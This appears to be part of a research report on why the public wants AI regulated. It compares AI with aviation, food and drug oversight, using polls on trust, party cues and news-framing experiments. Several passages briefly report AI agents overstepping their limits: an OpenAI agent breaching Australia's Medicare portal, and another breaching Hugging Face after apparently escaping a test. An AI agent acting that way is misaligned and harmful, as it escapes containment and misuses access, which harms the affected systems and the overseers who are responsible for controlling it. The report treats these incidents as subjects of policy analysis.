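### The 737 MAX and the Washington collision

The account also implies that people should lose confidence in a regulator when it fails. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that the FAA had certified pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and it grounded the aircraft only after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so.

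The damage to public confidence is hard to measure. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, AP-NORC (2024) found that only about 20% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in what federal agencies, airlines or manufacturers did to keep flying safe. About 40% had a great deal of confidence in pilots and air traffic controllers.

Those figures are low, but 62% had at least moderate confidence in the federal agencies. This is close to the result from July 1996, long before the MAX existed, when 63% told Gallup they had a great deal or a moderate amount of confidence in the FAA's safety efforts. The questions were worded differently, and 1996 was also a bad year for crashes, but a regulator's failure doesn't seem to have reduced confidence much in the long run.

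On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger plane collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the first major crash of an American airliner since 2009. Less than two weeks later, after two more fatal crashes, in Philadelphia and Alaska, AP-NORC polled 1,112 adults. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% called flying safe, down from 71% a year earlier. Confidence in the federal agencies had fallen from 62% to 55%.

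But the fall in confidence in the agencies came from Democrats. The share of Democrats who were confident dropped from 73% to 60%, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025). If Democrats were about 45% of the sample, their drop accounts for about 6 of the 7 points. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden nine days before the collision, so many Democrats may have been reacting to the change of president. The fall in the share of people who called flying safe is better evidence that the crashes affected opinion, because it was concentrated among independents. Even so, each 7-point fall is only slightly larger than the margin of error for comparing two polls of this size, about 6 points.

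In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of airlines was almost the same in August 2025, seven months after the collision, as in September 2024. The polls would have missed any increase that faded between those dates. In a survey for the travel site The Points Guy (2026), 74% of Americans called flying safe. This may mean that confidence has recovered, but a different pollster ran that survey.

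### AI before a disaster

Public demand for safety rules can grow without a major disaster. The share of Americans who wanted AI more regulated rose from 57% to 79% in three years, although AI had caused no single accident on the scale of the sulfanilamide poisonings or the Grand Canyon mid-air collision.

The laws of 1906 and 1926 didn't need a mass-casualty accident either, so this is less of an exception than it seems. Kingdon's original theory also allowed for symbols, which catch on because they sum up something people already vaguely sense. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. ChatGPT may have been a similar symbol for AI, giving people something specific to attach their worries to. Birkland would not count ChatGPT as a focusing event, because a product used everywhere has no particular time and place.

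Polls can't show whether ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed opinion about regulation. In a poll that month, 82% of Americans backed government regulation of AI, and in YouGov's poll the following February, 57% wanted more of it. These figures don't show that support fell, because backing regulation is different from wanting more of it. Monmouth University's poll about an FDA-style agency can't serve as a baseline, because it was conducted in January 2023, after the release.

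Surveys that repeat the same question over time are more informative, though none began before ChatGPT. YouGov's biggest increase came between February 2023 and September 2024, when millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time. Those months also included a widely publicised call to pause AI research and Sam Altman's appeal to the Senate for a licensing agency. Opinion on specific rules was steadier. In the University of Maryland's surveys, support for testing some AI before release hardly changed between March 2024 and August 2025, despite the release of many new models.

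In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. YouGov's latest poll was in March, too early to show whether this affected public opinion. Fox News asked voters in May how urgent AI regulation was, but that question was different from YouGov's. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September and found that opposition to local data centres had risen, but electricity prices are a likelier reason than a model few voters could have used.

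A pollster who was already interviewing people when such news broke could test its effect by comparing answers given before and after it. With two similar groups of 600 people, a change of about 5 points in support for regulation would be larger than the sampling error. The shorter the time between the two sets of interviews, the less likely it is that something else caused the change.

Australia may offer the best chance to study how an AI incident affects public opinion on regulation. The SARA survey asked Australians about AI in 2025, before the OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June 2026 and the breach became public that September. Repeating the survey's question about aviation-level safety would show little, because 94% agreed the first time. Repeating its question about too little regulation could show a larger rise, because 74% were worried in 2025.

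Politicians can react to an incident whether or not public opinion moves. Within two months of the disclosure, the Australian government was planning stricter AI rules, although it had dropped its proposal for mandatory guardrails the previous December. The prime minister had called the breach's direct effects minor, so it lacked the sympathetic victims that most focusing events have. But it had a clear cause, and there was a proposal ready to revive. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, almost as quickly as Monroney introduced his bill in 1958. Monroney's bill became law in three months, but the AI bill, introduced in July, had not passed by early December.

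AI companies also have less reason to want rules than the airlines of the 1920s did, because those airlines had to persuade nervous customers to fly. A third of American adults had tried ChatGPT by early 2025 without any regulator's approval, so fear of the product was not stopping OpenAI from growing.

Many AI harms would make poor focusing events. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Cobb and Primo quote, thought aviation was unusually favourable to safety partly because its victims are immediately apparent and can include members of Congress. If faulty software turns someone down for a job, neither that person nor anyone else may ever discover the error.

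It is harder for AI than for aviation to earn acceptance through a good safety record. Airline accidents are easy to count, and the federal government has investigated them since 1926. American AI companies have no general federal duty to report dangerous incidents, so even if AI became steadily safer for 20 years, nobody could prove it with figures like those for air travel.

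## Trust in regulators, companies and political parties

Trust is a third possible explanation for public attitudes. People may accept strict rules for aircraft and medicines because they trust the officials who enforce them. If so, people who distrust the government should be reluctant to let it regulate AI. Alternatively, people may want rules because they distrust companies, and then they could want AI regulated even by a government they expect to do it badly.

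American polls fit the second account better, since most people want more AI regulation and most also doubt that the government can regulate AI well. Trust in government seems to matter more for how people judge a particular regulator, and in the United States that increasingly depends on which party holds the presidency.

### Confidence in the older regulators

Americans have more confidence in the government's oversight of food, medicines and flying than in its ability to regulate AI, but their confidence is limited in all four areas. The figures below come from an AP-NORC poll taken after the Washington collision, WYDaily's *Nonpartisan Poll Finds ‘Remarkably Low’ Trust in Federal Health Agencies* (2025), a Gallup poll reported by WTMA (2025), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, and a Fox News poll of registered voters.

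| Subject | Answer | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air safety | At least moderate confidence in federal agencies | 55% | February 2025 |
| Prescription drugs | At least some confidence in federal agencies | 46% | 2025 |
| Food safety | A great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government | 53% | August 2025 |
| Public health information | Confident that the FDA's is trustworthy | 59% | August 2026 |
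| AI | A great deal of or some confidence in the federal government | 36% | January 2026 |

The closest comparison is between food and AI, because both questions were about the federal government and offered similar answer options. Confidence is 17 points lower for AI than for food. The FDA's 59% is harder to use because it measures whether people believe what the agency tells them about public health. Someone could doubt its advice on vaccines but still trust it to test a heart drug.

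Confidence in the older regulators has also been falling. In September 2024, 73% trusted the FDA's information, and the share who were "very confident" in it has since dropped from 23% to 11%. Gallup put confidence in the government to keep food safe at 68% in 2019. Only 12% of Americans now have a "great deal" of such confidence, according to Food Safety News' *U.S. consumers’ faith in government’s ability to keep food safe*.

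Fewer than 35% of Americans gave the FAA a positive rating in a September 2025 Gallup poll, according to Axios' *Americans' ratings for key federal agencies plunge* (2025). This is lower than AP-NORC's 55% but doesn't contradict it, because Gallup asked a different question and its scale includes "only fair", which doesn't count as positive.

About a third of Americans praised the FAA, but in YouGov's polls about eight in ten wanted airlines regulated at least as much as they are now. People can evidently accept safety rules without thinking highly of the agency that enforces them. Lower confidence in food oversight hasn't turned people against food regulation either, since more Americans wanted extra regulation of food in 2025 than in 2023.

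### Why people might want rules from a government they distrust

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues tried to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments often want more government intervention. They summed up their answer as "Government is bad, but business is worse."

Their argument rests on a simple model. A share *u* of the population is "uncivic", meaning that any business these people run harms everyone else, for example by polluting or by selling dangerous goods. The harm from each such business is *e*, which is greater than 1. Each business also produces something worth between 0 and 1, or ½ on average. With no rules, everyone starts a business, and the average benefit to society is

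½ − *u* × *e*.

With rules, every business needs an official's permission. Honest officials refuse everyone, because they can't tell harmful businesses from harmless ones. Dishonest officials, who are also a share *u* of the population, sell permission for a bribe. Only uncivic people will pay it, and only the more productive half of their businesses can afford to. Those businesses produce ¾ on average, so the benefit to society is

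(*u*² ÷ 2) × (¾ − *e*).

The case for regulation depends on how many businesses people expect to be harmful. If *e* is 2 and half the population is uncivic, the result without rules is a loss of 0.5. Corrupt rules reduce the loss to about 0.16, because the share of people running a harmful business falls from 50% to 12.5%. People are therefore better off with the rules, even though officials take bribes and honest businesses can't open. If only a tenth of the population is uncivic, having no rules produces a gain of 0.3, which regulation would eliminate.

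The evidence comes mainly from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in dozens of countries since 1981. In countries where more people said "you can't be too careful" in dealing with others, entrepreneurs had to complete more official steps to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of these differences between countries.

Comparing individuals within the same country is a better test. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility. Those with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.20 points closer to government responsibility than others of the same age, sex, education and income. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored 0.03 points closer, which is indistinguishable from zero. Distrust of officials therefore didn't reduce the demand for government, as the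 model predicts.

In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, and those who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely.

These effects are small. A difference of 0.20 is about 2% of the scale's length, so distrust of companies explains very little of why one person wants more government than another. In addition, the survey questions were about wages, prices, competition and the role of the state, not product safety, and someone can oppose price controls but still want the government to test medicines.

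### Whether the argument fits AI

Many Americans appear to want more regulation of AI from a government they distrust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In a YouGov survey a few weeks later, 79% wanted AI to be more regulated. If the two samples represent roughly the same population, at least 46% of Americans held both views.

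In the Pew survey, about six in ten respondents lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and slightly more lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. These are different tasks, so the gap doesn't show which institution people distrust more.

In a 2026 poll, 52% of voters considered big technology companies the greater threat to the country's future and 47% said big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, only 35% had chosen technology companies, while 58% had chosen the government. That reversal fits the theory that distrust of companies increases demand for AI regulation, and that demand grew over part of the same period. But nearly half of voters still consider the government the greater threat, and many of them must also want more AI regulation, so distrust of companies can't be the whole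 reason.

Changes in party opinion since 2024 provide a better test, because confidence in the government moved sharply and in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of each party with little or no confidence:

| | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
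| In companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

People do not seem to need to trust the government before they ask it to regulate AI. Democrats' demand for regulation barely changed as their trust in the government fell. In YouGov's polls, 80% of them wanted more regulation in September 2024 and 76% in August 2025. Republicans became more confident in the government, and their demand hardly changed either.

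The strongest evidence against the theory comes from a survey of individuals in seven countries. Before their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, and measured their confidence in the government and in technology companies on seven-point scales. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that neither kind of trust predicted support for regulation after controlling for traits such as age, education, ideology and perceived risk.

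Controlling for perceived risk may have hidden part of the effect of distrust. People who distrust AI companies will probably consider AI riskier as a result, and want it regulated for that reason. Comparing people who perceive the same level of risk leaves out this indirect effect. Pooling seven countries can also hide a relationship that exists in some if the opposite relationship exists in others. And people can agree that AI "requires regulation" while thinking that companies should write the rules.

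After accounting for perceived risk, Bullock and colleagues found that Americans who trusted AI companies less were somewhat more likely to support slowing AI down. Distrust of companies may therefore add a little to demand for AI rules, though far less than perceived danger does.

### Differences between countries

The economists' theory also predicts that people will want the most regulation in countries where they trust one another least. In the economists' data, this trust was typically lowest in Latin American and African countries and highest in Nordic and English-speaking ones. If the theory holds for AI, Brazilians and South Africans would be keener to regulate it than Britons and Americans.

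Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found that support for AI regulation was highest in China, the UK and the US, lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, although most people in every country agreed that AI needs regulation. Brazilians and South Africans were also more open than most to letting technology companies develop the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research suggesting that people look for alternatives to the state when it is poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology. If that is right, a weak government can reduce demand for regulation, whereas in the economists' model people want rules even from corrupt officials. Seven countries are too few to establish which explanation is correct.

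In a larger study, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Of those surveyed, 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. At least 13% must have held both opinions, so thinking regulation is necessary doesn't always mean wanting new rules. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. This could help explain why Indians and South Africans are less insistent on regulation than Britons. But trusting AI systems is different from trusting the companies that make them or the governments that oversee them.

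### Who people want in charge

Most people want a public body to oversee AI but are less sure which one. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents, run with the Alan Turing Institute. In it, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. Over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, not just private companies, to oversee AI safety. In a later poll for the institute, 89% called independent regulation important.

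American polls that propose a single body for AI also find large majorities in favour. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% supported a bipartisan agency. Voters in competitive areas overwhelmingly favoured a new federal agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

Public agreement weakens when pollsters ask people to choose who should regulate AI. Balara reported that a Fox News poll in December 2025 found little agreement on this question. When Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people whom they trusted, independent experts came first. When pollsters ask about one body at a time, several can win majority support even if none is most people's first choice.

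Many Americans are unsure which level of government should lead on regulating AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. Only 1% were unsure whether there was too little AI regulation. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government (57% to 48%), although they had less confidence in it in Pew's survey that same month. They may have been thinking of the federal government as a lasting institution rather than of the current administration.

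Americans also trust career scientists at the federal health agencies more than the agencies' leaders. In a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 67% trusted the scientists to provide reliable information, but only 43% trusted the leaders. An AI regulator run by technical staff might therefore start with more public confidence than polls about "the government" suggest.

The British survey is less encouraging for anyone who wants AI approved like a medicine. Respondents could tick any measures that would make them more comfortable with AI, and 72% ticked laws that ban some uses and guide the rest. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, show that fewer ticked an assurance that a government regulator had deemed the AI acceptable, at 58% of people with left-wing views and 55% of people with right-wing views. Britons seem to find a law more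 reassuring than an official's judgement about a product, although the option of laws also offered more, since it covered all AI and included bans.

### How independent the older regulators are

The older industries mostly don't have the kind of "independent" regulator that people ask for in AI. The president appoints the head of the FDA with the Senate's approval and can dismiss them at any time. The FDA is also part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary can overrule it. In 2011 Kathleen Sebelius did so when the FDA wanted to let younger teenagers buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription.

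The head of the FAA has a five-year term, which is meant to provide some protection from politics. But Michael Whitaker, who took the job in 2023, left on the day Donald Trump returned to office. The Department of Agriculture, which inspects American meat, also promotes the sale of farm products.

Britain's Food Standards Agency is more independent of ministers than the medicines regulator, which is part of the health department. After the BSE crisis, the government separated food safety from the ministry that represented farmers. A board runs the agency instead of a minister, and the agency can publish its advice to ministers, who still make the law. The Civil Aviation Authority is a public corporation funded largely by charges on airlines and other users.

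The bodies that now oversee AI are formally less independent than these. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission.

A bipartisan agency like the one in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll would resemble the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. By law, no more than three of the commission's five members may belong to the same party. In May 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, and the Supreme Court let the removals stand while the case continued. Limits on party membership may not keep an AI regulator independent if the president can dismiss its members.

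In a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, fewer than half of Americans said they were confident in the independence of the FDA and two other federal agencies. Yet most people still take FDA-approved medicines. Independence may matter more for AI, because a new regulator would have no record of safe products to reassure people who distrust its leaders.

### Party and ideology

The size of the partisan gap on AI regulation depends on the question, although some accounts describe the issue as one that hardly divides the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. When the centre repeated the question in June and July 2026, the shares were 80% and 58%.

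The parties differ much less in their opposition to regulation. In the summer survey, 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The gap arises because 31% of Republicans said it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing approval of Trump rather than of any particular policy. Democrats also want more intensive regulation, according to the polling company Verasight, so the parties might disagree more about how strict the rules should be than about whether to have any.

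The centre also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but only one point smaller than the gap for prescription drug costs. Naming two presidential candidates led people to answer largely along party lines. However, AI regulation had the highest share who expected no difference, at 24%.

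In Britain, ideology makes little difference to support for AI rules. Sippy and colleagues found that 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents and 70% of the most right-wing third would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it. This gap is much smaller than the American party gap, although the right-wing group saw more net benefit in seven of the eight uses of AI in the survey.

Libertarians in the same study were keener than authoritarians, by 77% to 67%. The British scale mainly measures views on matters such as obedience, tradition and punishment, so a libertarian on it is not necessarily someone who wants less government. People at its authoritarian end were much more positive about police use of facial recognition, so they may have been less attracted to a law that would ban some uses of AI.

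Most of these small differences remained statistically significant when the researchers accounted for age, education, ethnicity, income and digital skills. Income and digital skills were more strongly related to views on regulation than ideology was. Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between left-right ideology and support for AI regulation across their seven countries. The larger gap in the United States may therefore come more from loyalty to parties and their leaders than from beliefs about the role of the state.

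### How party leaders could widen the gap

Most voters know little about AI policy, so they may rely on what their party's leaders say. Political scientists call these signals party cues.

Trust in food regulation can quickly shift in opposite directions between parties when leaders change. WTMA reports that between 2024 and 2025, the share of Democrats who were confident in the government to keep food safe fell from 74% to 48%, while the share of Republicans rose from 50% to 62%. Independents stayed at 52%. The new administration is the most likely reason for such large changes.

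Party reactions don't explain the whole decline in confidence, however. If the three groups are about equal in size, the national figure had already fallen from 68% in 2019 to about 59% in 2024, so most of the decline came before Trump's return.

Trust in vaccine information from the FDA has followed a similar pattern, rising by 10 points among Republicans and falling by 19 among Democrats since 2023, according to KFF. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans' and Democrats' views of other federal agencies had also shifted by large amounts in opposite directions, while the agencies' overall ratings had changed only modestly.

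Confidence in AI regulation has already reversed in the same way. By March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to another Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, so some Democrats may have been reacting to policy as well as to the president. In the Fox News poll of January 2026, Trump's MAGA supporters (57%) and Republican men (55%) were among the few groups in which most people were confident.

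So far, party loyalty has changed whom people trust to regulate AI much more than whether they want it regulated. That may change once Congress creates an agency and people judge its actual leaders. A Democrat who supports pre-market approval in principle might reject the decisions of a regulator Trump appointed, and Republicans could do the same under a Democratic president.

Republican voters have received mixed signals about the rules themselves. Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but the September accord called for outside audits. Neither gave his supporters a clear reason to change their minds about regulation.

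## How news coverage and framing of risk affect support for regulation

News coverage may also help explain why people want new rules for some industries more than for others. Most people have never seen a plane crash or met someone harmed by a bad medicine, so they learn about these dangers, like most dangers of AI, mainly from the news. In experiments, people who read about AI's harms become slightly more supportive of regulating it. But most people already want rules before they read anything, and researchers have usually measured the effect within minutes of the reading.

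### From an event to an opinion about rules

News coverage affects support for regulation in several steps, and its effect can disappear at any of them. An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, illustrates these steps.

The event first has to be reported. An airline can't hide a crash, but an AI company with no legal duty to report an incident could keep quiet about it. Editors then decide how often to return to the story, and reporters choose what to present as the cause and whom to blame. They could write that an agent escaped from its test, that OpenAI contained it badly, or that Congress had passed no law to prevent it. Readers may come to see AI as more dangerous, but they still have to decide who should act. Someone who blames OpenAI may want the company to improve its tests, while someone who blames Congress is more likely to want a law.

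People who see AI as dangerous tend to want more rules for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation. However, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who looked for information about AI were more aware of EU rules, but this did not directly make them more supportive. Their support depended more on whether they thought existing rules went far enough.

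Support for regulation may depend as much on whom people blame for a harm as on how large the danger is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, says that Americans tend to blame harm from AI on the person who misused it, and so underestimate the need to regulate the industry. The institute's other guide, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), recommends describing AI as a matter of who holds power, which it says increases support for regulation.

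The FrameWorks Institute tested its messages on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions, while a control group read nothing. The messages were about what AI is and how it can be biased, so the results may not apply to rules meant to prevent accidents.

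### Agenda-setting, framing and social amplification

Agenda-setting is the theory that the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the ranking of issues in their answers with the ranking in the news those voters could see. The correlation was 0.97, but it could also have arisen because editors were covering what voters already cared about.

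Shanto Iyengar and colleagues ruled out that explanation in the early 1980s by editing the evening news. For a week, some participants watched broadcasts with extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences, and defence rose from sixth to second in their ranking of eight problems by importance. Agenda-setting affects an issue's salience, or how much it matters to people compared with other issues, so it could make AI regulation more important to voters without changing how many support it.

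Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out. In the 1990s Thomas Nelson and colleagues showed students one of two television reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the report about free speech were more willing to let the Klan speak than those who saw the one about public disorder. A report about AI in hospitals could likewise emphasise earlier diagnoses or missed tumours, and be accurate either way.

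In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk, to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm while some serious ones attract little attention. In their account, journalists, officials, campaigners and ordinary people pass on information about a hazard, and each can strengthen or weaken the message. The public reaction can then have consequences, such as lost sales, lawsuits or new regulation, which may far exceed the original damage.

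Two studies give the theory some support. Ortwin Renn and colleagues examined 128 hazardous events and found that public reactions were more closely related to the number of people exposed than to the amount of harm done. Lynn Frewer and colleagues surveyed Britons about genetically modified food before, during and after a surge of news stories in 1999. Perceived risk rose and fell with the coverage, but people still saw less benefit in the food a year later.

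The word "amplification" implies that public concern can be measured against a correct level. Accident records provide that level for air travel, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

### Coverage of crashes, food and medicines

Plane crashes get far more coverage than their death toll would suggest. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted front-page stories in the New York Times over a year in the late 1980s. He found about 138 stories per 1,000 deaths on commercial jets, compared with about 2 per 1,000 deaths from AIDS and 0.02 per 1,000 deaths from cancer. This difference in coverage may help explain why most Americans told Gallup at the time that flying was becoming less safe.

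A crash also gives reporters most of what they need for a story about regulation. It has identifiable victims, and in the United States a federal agency investigates the cause and recommends changes, which produces more news months later. Food scares are often similar, with sick customers, a suspect product and an agency that can announce a recall.

News about medicines is often more favourable. Ray Moynihan and colleagues studied 207 American newspaper and television stories from the 1990s about three drugs. Only 47% mentioned possible harm to patients, and 30% mentioned the cost. Such stories would have given people little reason to ask for stricter rules, yet pharmaceuticals have long ranked high in YouGov's polls on regulation, perhaps because of drug prices.

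AI incidents rarely come with an official investigation, so journalists often have to establish what happened. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, point out that reporters helped expose both a scandal over wrongly withdrawn child benefits in the Netherlands and bias in software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Newspaper articles are also the source of many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Fatal airline crashes almost always make the news, but some AI harms may go unreported because no journalist looks into them.

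### What AI news is about

Before ChatGPT, much AI news was about products. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or projects, and a third of the people and organisations that reporters cited came from industry. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues (2019) studied 399 articles from five American newspapers and found that the articles mentioned benefits more often than risks.

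Coverage was more mixed after ChatGPT's release. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and found that they alternated between presenting AI as very promising and as seriously dangerous. But Lu Xian and colleagues (2024) analysed about 25,000 English-language articles on generative AI and found that most were neutral or positive. Regulation and security were among the main topics, and business stories were especially positive.

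Allaham and colleagues made the largest count of AI harms in the news. They collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 12,385 articles (40%) that described harm from AI. In the drug coverage, 47% of stories mentioned possible harm, so the AI coverage is not clearly more alarming.

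The 40% is approximate. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, mostly from sites without paywalls. The model also seems to have missed some relevant articles. It found an effect of AI, good or bad, in 67% of articles, whereas the researchers found one in 77% of a random sample they read themselves.

Among the American articles that described harm, 37% mentioned economic, social or environmental damage, 31% mentioned deliberate misuse, and 20% mentioned failures or dangerous abilities of AI systems. The last category is closest to what aviation and medicines regulators try to prevent. These categories describe harms, so they don't show how many articles proposed a law or mentioned a regulator.

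The harms also varied with an outlet's politics. The figures below show the share of harm stories in American outlets that mentioned each type:

| Type of harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
| Economic, social and environmental damage | 37% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

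Right-wing outlets covered AI misuse and discrimination more than left-wing outlets did, but they often blamed different actors. Some of their stories accused the government of using AI to suppress conservative opinions. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software had discriminated against applicants of colour and that police had arrested a pregnant woman after a false facial-recognition match. Readers of either could conclude that AI is dangerous, but someone who fears government censorship has less reason to want a powerful federal AI agency.

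### Stories about human extinction

Some critics argue that news about AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms it already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If the critics are right, such stories could weaken support for rules on bias or fraud while increasing fear of AI.

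*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

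Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who saw these headlines rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

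Readers therefore seem able to worry about both extinction and present harms, but editors and politicians have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or what regulators work on. It also cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by attracting hype and investment. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction.

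Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance in their second experiment, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result, so it doesn't show whether fear of extinction makes people want more regulation.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and by 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend, the study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

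### Stories about other harms and benefits

Other experiments have measured support for government action directly. One, in May 2024, involved about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks to jobs, health care, safety and education, others read a similar article on its benefits, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Those who read about the risks rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale. The article on benefits had no clear effect on that rating.

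The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Those left in the two article groups may therefore have been more careful readers than people in the control group, which could have affected the comparison.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested stories about AI and jobs by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician, or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

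In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about either the energy AI uses or the energy it could save. A control group read neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 to 100.

| Experiment | Effect of a negative message | Effect of a positive message |
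|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles, importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | +0.21 | No clear effect |
| Battiston and colleagues, share wanting intervention | +6.7 points | −2.6 points |
| Brodeur and colleagues, support for environmental rules (−100 to 100) | +5.4 | −4.2* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero at the 5% level.

Negative messages had the larger effect in all three experiments. Even so, a shift of 0.21 is only 3.5% of a scale from 1 to 7, and a shift of 5.4 is less than 3% of a scale from −100 to 100. Messages changed beliefs about AI much more than support for rules. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the text about energy use lowered people's rating of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a 200-point scale.

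Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made little difference. The length of the text may matter more. In an earlier American experiment, 55% of people who read a single sentence about AI's dangers supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

Battiston and colleagues also found that all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for a group of policies that included stronger regulation of big technology companies. The effect was close to the threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, raising the subject may increase support for regulation, whatever the message.

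However, people did not become more willing to act. Non-pessimistic statements reduced willingness to sign a petition about AI by about 3 points. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3% did.

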